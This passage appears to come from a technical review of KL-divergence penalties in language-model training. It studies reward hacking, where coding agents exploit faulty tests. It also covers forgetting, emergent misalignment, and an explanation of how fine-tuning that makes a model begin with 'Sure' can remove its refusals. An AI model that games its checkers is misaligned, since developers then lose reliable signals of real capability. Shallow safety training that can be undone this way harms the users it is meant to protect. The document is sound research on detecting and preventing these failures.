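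*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) provides better evidence. It repaired faulty tests during training instead of restraining the policy. Without repairs, agents exploited the tests in 36.9% of attempts on average over 160 training steps. With repairs, the rate was 0.3% for one version of the method and 0.06% for another. The share of new tasks that agents truly solved rose from 9.5% to 19.0% and 19.7%, respectively. Repair therefore nearly eliminated the exploits and improved capability. The KL penalties in the Countdown and multiplication experiments did not achieve both.

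Even with a correct checker, a model can get worse at hard questions during training. Ackermann and colleagues also trained a model without regularization on MATH, a harder set of problems, using a reward based on stored answers. After step 250, accuracy on the easiest fifth of questions kept improving, from 87.0% to 87.9%, while accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3%. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth rose from 15.4% to 16.2%.

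The larger problem is that many checkers are incorrect. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded attempts from the data used to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter programming agent. In 19.4% of them, the program passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a case described in the bug report. A model trained on such attempts may learn the exploits before reinforcement learning begins, and a reference model copied from it will then have them too.

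This helps explain why the penalty helped so much with an AI judge and so little with gameable tests. The policy fooled the judge with masses of brackets and invented tags, which the reference model would rarely write. The coding models had read about their exploits in a prompt or seen them in training data. A penalty is worth considering for exploits the reference model would rarely produce, but those it already knows call for a better checker.

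Developers who repair a checker should start with mistakes that the model makes on many problems. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equally many errors. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when the repair removed a wrong answer that passed on every problem, and 90.9% when it removed scattered wrong answers. At a higher learning rate, the difference was 38 percentage points. Repairs also need testing, because 61.9% of the new tests that language models wrote for the coding audit rejected the correct solution.

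## Forgetting, lost safety training and loss of variety

Even a perfect checker protects only the behavior it checks. A policy trained to write correct programs can get worse at translation, stop refusing dangerous requests, or start solving each problem in only one way, all without any error in the reward. Staying close to the reference model seems like a direct remedy, because the reference model still has whatever the policy might lose.

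### Forgetting

In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT models showed forgetting after reinforcement learning from human feedback, doing worse than the original GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers raised the KL coefficient to 100 times its usual value, but the declines remained and the reward fell substantially. Continuing to train on some of the original pretraining text alongside the reinforcement learning worked much better. This greatly reduced the declines, and labellers liked the responses just as much.

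A likely reason is that the penalty covered only the instructions used in reinforcement learning, while the pretraining text covered nearly everything else. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on forgetting that shows why this matters. If rewards run from 0 to 1, then

fall in average reward on an old task ≤ √(KL / 2)

The KL here compares the old policy with the new one over whole responses to prompts from the old task. A divergence of 0.02 nats limits the fall to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats or more, the formula allows a fall of 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

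The usual penalty measures divergence only on prompts from the new task. If that task is programming, the penalty could be zero even if the policy answered every medical question with nonsense. Real training rarely produces anything so extreme, because the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so how much a penalty on one task protects the others has to be measured.

### Does drift on the new task predict forgetting?

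Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. The models trained by reinforcement learning improved at the new task and lost almost nothing on the benchmarks, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by getting worse on the benchmarks.

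The researchers looked for a quantity that would predict how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence from the starting model on new-task prompts, averaged over the starting model's responses. They tested this most thoroughly on a small image classifier that had learned to recognise clothing and handwritten digits. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%.

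KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in the image classifier. Lambert's textbook quotes the 96% figure for several kinds of training, but it comes from the image classifier alone.

Shenfeld and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, so their finding that divergence predicts forgetting doesn't establish that penalising divergence would reduce it. They came closest to testing an intervention on the image classifier, where they could calculate which labels would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This supports the idea that a solution closer to the starting model preserves more, at least in a small network with two tasks.

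Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve Countdown number puzzles. They measured forgetting on the other tasks, mathematics and two safety tests. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score on those other tasks by 28 to 39 percentage points, depending on the new task. GRPO lowered it by 3.4 points for one new task and not at all for the other two.

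The researchers then repeated the GRPO runs with the KL coefficient β set to zero instead of 0.05. Removing the penalty made little difference to learning or forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Because the researchers updated the policy immediately after each batch, clipping had no effect and could not have compensated for the missing penalty.

Both teams conclude that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model learns from its own responses. Reinforcement learning mostly makes the model's existing behaviour more frequent, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards text it might never have written. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote fresh training responses at the start of each pass through the data, but that using only the original model's responses was not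 enough.

KL was a weaker predictor in their experiments, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. One Qwen model had a divergence of only 3.0 after supervised fine-tuning on general knowledge, yet its average score on other tasks fell by 14 points. A Llama model trained with GRPO on Countdown had a divergence of 70.6 and showed no forgetting. Each divergence estimate used only 100 prompts, but the large gap between these two suggests that no single KL threshold would be safe for every task.

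### When reinforcement learning forgets too

Luo and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they trained models that read both images and text on five tasks in a row, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that the starting models did badly on, since a model may retain an ability more easily if pretraining already covered it. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the five tasks, measured right after it learned each one and again at the end of the sequence.

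| Training method | Right after each task | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO, KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

The penalty reduced forgetting in this model from about 11 points to 6.5. Luo and colleagues report that it slowed learning at all three model sizes they tried and did not consistently improve final accuracy. Their own method penalizes changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters instead gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so the choice of parameters matters.

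A KL penalty seems to help even less in supervised fine-tuning, where forgetting is usually worse. Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked answers to finance or science questions. Without a penalty, training on the finance data lowered the model's average on five general benchmarks from 81.0 to 23.7. The researchers also tried a KL penalty on the training responses at three strengths. Weak penalties left forgetting essentially unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce learning without restoring the old abilities.

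Their alternative restricts the weights instead of the outputs. It ranks the directions in each weight matrix by how strongly they affect the result and lets training change only the weakest 1%. With this restriction, the benchmark average after finance training was 82.3, and the model learned the finance task slightly better than before. On an older Qwen model, the method made no difference to forgetting after science training.

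A much stronger penalty might do better. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple regularisation reduced forgetting with a KL coefficient of 10, 100 times the largest that Chavan and colleagues tried. It also used a small learning rate, which reduces forgetting by itself.

### The first few tokens of a refusal

A model can also forget its safety training, even when the people fine-tuning it mean no harm.

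*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens of a response. A model that begins with an apology goes on to refuse, but if something makes it begin with "Sure", it may continue much as it would have without safety training.

This means fine-tuning can remove refusals with only a small KL divergence. Suppose a safe model begins its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 1,000 times, and always gives a harmful answer when it does. A policy that always begins with "Sure" and otherwise copies the safe model has a KL divergence from it of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. All of this comes from the first token, and averaged over a 500-token response it is only 0.014 nats per token, which looks like almost no change. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment exploited the same weakness,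 since one early change altered the rest of the conversation.

The 2024 paper therefore proposes a tighter limit on changes to a response's first tokens than on changes to later ones. The model can still learn new content later in the response, but its opening is harder to change. The paper reports that this helps against harmful fine-tuning, and warns that attackers may adapt. It also proposes extra training data that teach a model to be safe beyond its opening words, so that one wrong token matters less.

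*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) constrains fine-tuning on the tokens whose probabilities changed a lot during safety training, wherever they appear in the response. To find these tokens, the method has a safe model answer harmful questions, then compares the probability it gives each token with the probability from before safety training. This could protect a refusal that begins in the middle of a response, provided the harmful questions used to find the tokens resemble the ones users later ask.

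### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original experiments, models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defences that a company could apply while customers fine-tune its models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, with 5,400 examples of each. Three of the defences did well:

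- A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, which compares the model with the original safe one on the customer's training data.
- A persona vector, which pushes the model's internal activations towards "evil" during training. The weights then have less reason to move in that direction, and the push is absent when people use the model.
- Selected safe data, which adds 5% more examples of ordinary helpful answers. The researchers chose examples that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than the safe model did, and left out refusals.

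The table shows how often the fine-tuned models gave coherent but misaligned answers to general questions, according to an AI judge.

| Training data | No defence | KL penalty | Persona vector | Selected safe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

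The KL penalty cut misaligned answers by 90% to 92%, and its models gave the fewest incoherent answers in all four cases. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is consistent. The general questions were unlike the training data, so a penalty can also protect behaviour on prompts where it isn't computed. The formula from Luo and colleagues implies only that such protection isn't guaranteed.

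Part of the protection probably came from the model learning less overall, since the penalty also reduced bad answers within the training subject by 31% to 62%. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback because they want a defence that lets customers teach a model any narrow behaviour they choose. A company might reasonably welcome the reduction, though, when the narrow behaviour is writing insecure code.

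The drawback is clearer on harmless tasks. The researchers made up algebra exercises in which symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. They also tested questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers.

| Task | Before training | No defence | KL penalty | Selected safe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algebra | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% | 37.1% |
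| Swapped symbols, level 1 | 0% | 30.0% | 0% | 36.1% |
| Swapped symbols, level 2 | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.0% | 32.5% |
| Swapped symbols, level 3 | 0% | 37.7% | 0% | 38.5% |
| Faroese questions | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% | 40.3% |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped symbols, because the task requires answers to which the original model gives very low probability. It learned the Faroese task well despite starting from the same score of zero. The Faroese answers appear in the text that accompanies each question, so the model may have needed a smaller change than its starting score suggests. In a separate test of reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a KL penalty lowered accuracy only from 90.7% to 87.7%. A persona vector of the strength used above lowered it to 38.3%, below the untrained model's 66.3%.

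These runs were short, and a simple calculation suggests that longer training could weaken the protection. Suppose every training example gives a bad answer that the safe model would give once in 1,000 times. The training loss is −ln p plus a coefficient times the KL divergence from the safe model, where p is the trained model's probability of the bad answer. With the usual direction of KL, this loss is lowest when p is about 97% for a coefficient of 0.1, or about 18% for a coefficient of 1. In this example, a coefficient of 0.1 would therefore only delay the narrow bad behaviour, and the broad misalignment might follow.

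Removing the penalty is also risky. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that broad misalignment appeared after very little training without it. A company that offers fine-tuning would therefore have to apply the penalty every time.

The selected safe data did best overall, for much the same reason that pretraining text worked for InstructGPT. Both methods train the model on examples of the behaviour developers want to keep, instead of relying on a penalty applied on other prompts to preserve it.

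### Variety and the direction of KL

Researchers often blame loss of variety on the direction of the KL divergence. The usual illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL, which averages over the fitted curve, makes the curve settle on one peak. Minimising forward KL, which averages over the target, stretches the curve across both. Fine-tuning normally uses reverse KL, so it seems natural that the policy would end up with one kind of answer.

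GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that this depends on using a single bell curve. A language model can represent many peaks at once, and training that fully succeeds will match the target with either direction of KL. Chen and colleagues found that forgetting also depends on the number of bell curves. When a simulated policy was a single bell curve, reverse KL lost slightly more of the old behaviour than forward KL. When the policy had two separate bell curves, reverse KL moved one to the new task and left the other almost untouched, while forward KL lost some of the old behaviour.

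GX-Chen and colleagues therefore ask whether the distribution that training aims for is itself varied. With a reverse KL penalty, that distribution is ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where ρ is the reference model, r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.1 higher, then at β = 0.001 the optimum makes it about 10⁴³ times as likely. Two answers with the same score keep the ratio they had under the reference model, as exploits and correct answers did under a pass-or-fail check, so a correct but unusual answer stays unusual. In both cases, the policy can lose variety or fail to gain any because training has reached its target.

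A forward KL penalty has a different optimum:

π(y) = β · ρ(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is slightly above the highest reward and is chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the slope of the objective, r(y) + β · ρ(y) / π(y), to Λ for every response gives the formula. As β shrinks, this optimum also shifts probability towards the response with the highest reward, but much more gradually. The table shows the results of both formulas for two answers that are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0.9.

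| β | Share of the lower-scoring answer, reverse KL | Share of the lower-scoring answer, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | almost zero | 0.5% |

GX-Chen and colleagues are right that changing the direction of the KL divergence does not stop the policy from concentrating on one answer, but the direction does affect how much probability other answers keep. When rewards lie within a range of width w, the optimal policy under forward KL gives every response at least β / (w + β) of its reference probability. With pass-or-fail rewards (w = 1) and β = 0.1, every response keeps at least one-eleventh of its reference probability. Under reverse KL, the corresponding minimum shrinks exponentially as β falls.

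The drawback is weaker protection against new exploits. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million worthless response, reverse KL at β = 1 held that response to about 7 in a million, while GRPO's usual penalty let it reach half of the output. The formula for forward KL also gives one half, and GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have been estimating forward KL by accident.

More variety does not always help. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and reverse KL did better. The paper suggests that forward KL kept the policy more random than mathematics requires.

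### Restoring variety

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account by asking a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for a random number that was either 1 or 2. Both answers earned full reward. Across several values of β, all but one run with an ordinary reverse KL penalty ended up giving only one number, usually 1, the number the starting model was more likely to give.

This shows how easily variety disappears, but the optimum explains only part of the loss. With equal rewards, training that reached the optimum would keep the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so it would never turn a preference for 1 into a preference for 2. Some of the collapse must have come from the training process, for example chance differences in early batches that later updates amplified.

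Their remedy changes the rewards of good answers. It picks the good answer z that the reference model is most likely to give, then scores every other good answer y as

r(z) + β · ln(ρ(z) / ρ(y))

The bonus exactly cancels the KL penalty's bias toward common answers, so all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. In the number task, many runs with the bonus gave 1 and 2 about equally often and still followed the required format. The benefit was smaller in open-ended chat. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.96 under GRPO. It rose to 4.14 with a reverse KL penalty, a difference within the margin of error, and to 4.62 with a forward KL penalty. By another measure, based on meaning, every trained model's answers were less varied than the starting model's.

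*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability under the current policy. The policy then learns to produce each outcome with probability proportional to its reward, and it no longer needs a KL penalty to prevent collapse.

Both remedies are dangerous if the checker accepts exploits. Suppose a correct answer makes up half of the reference model's output, and an exploit that passes the same check makes up one in a million. An ordinary KL penalty keeps the correct answer 500,000 times as common as the exploit. Either remedy would make the two equally common, because it does not distinguish unusual solutions from exploits that pass the check.
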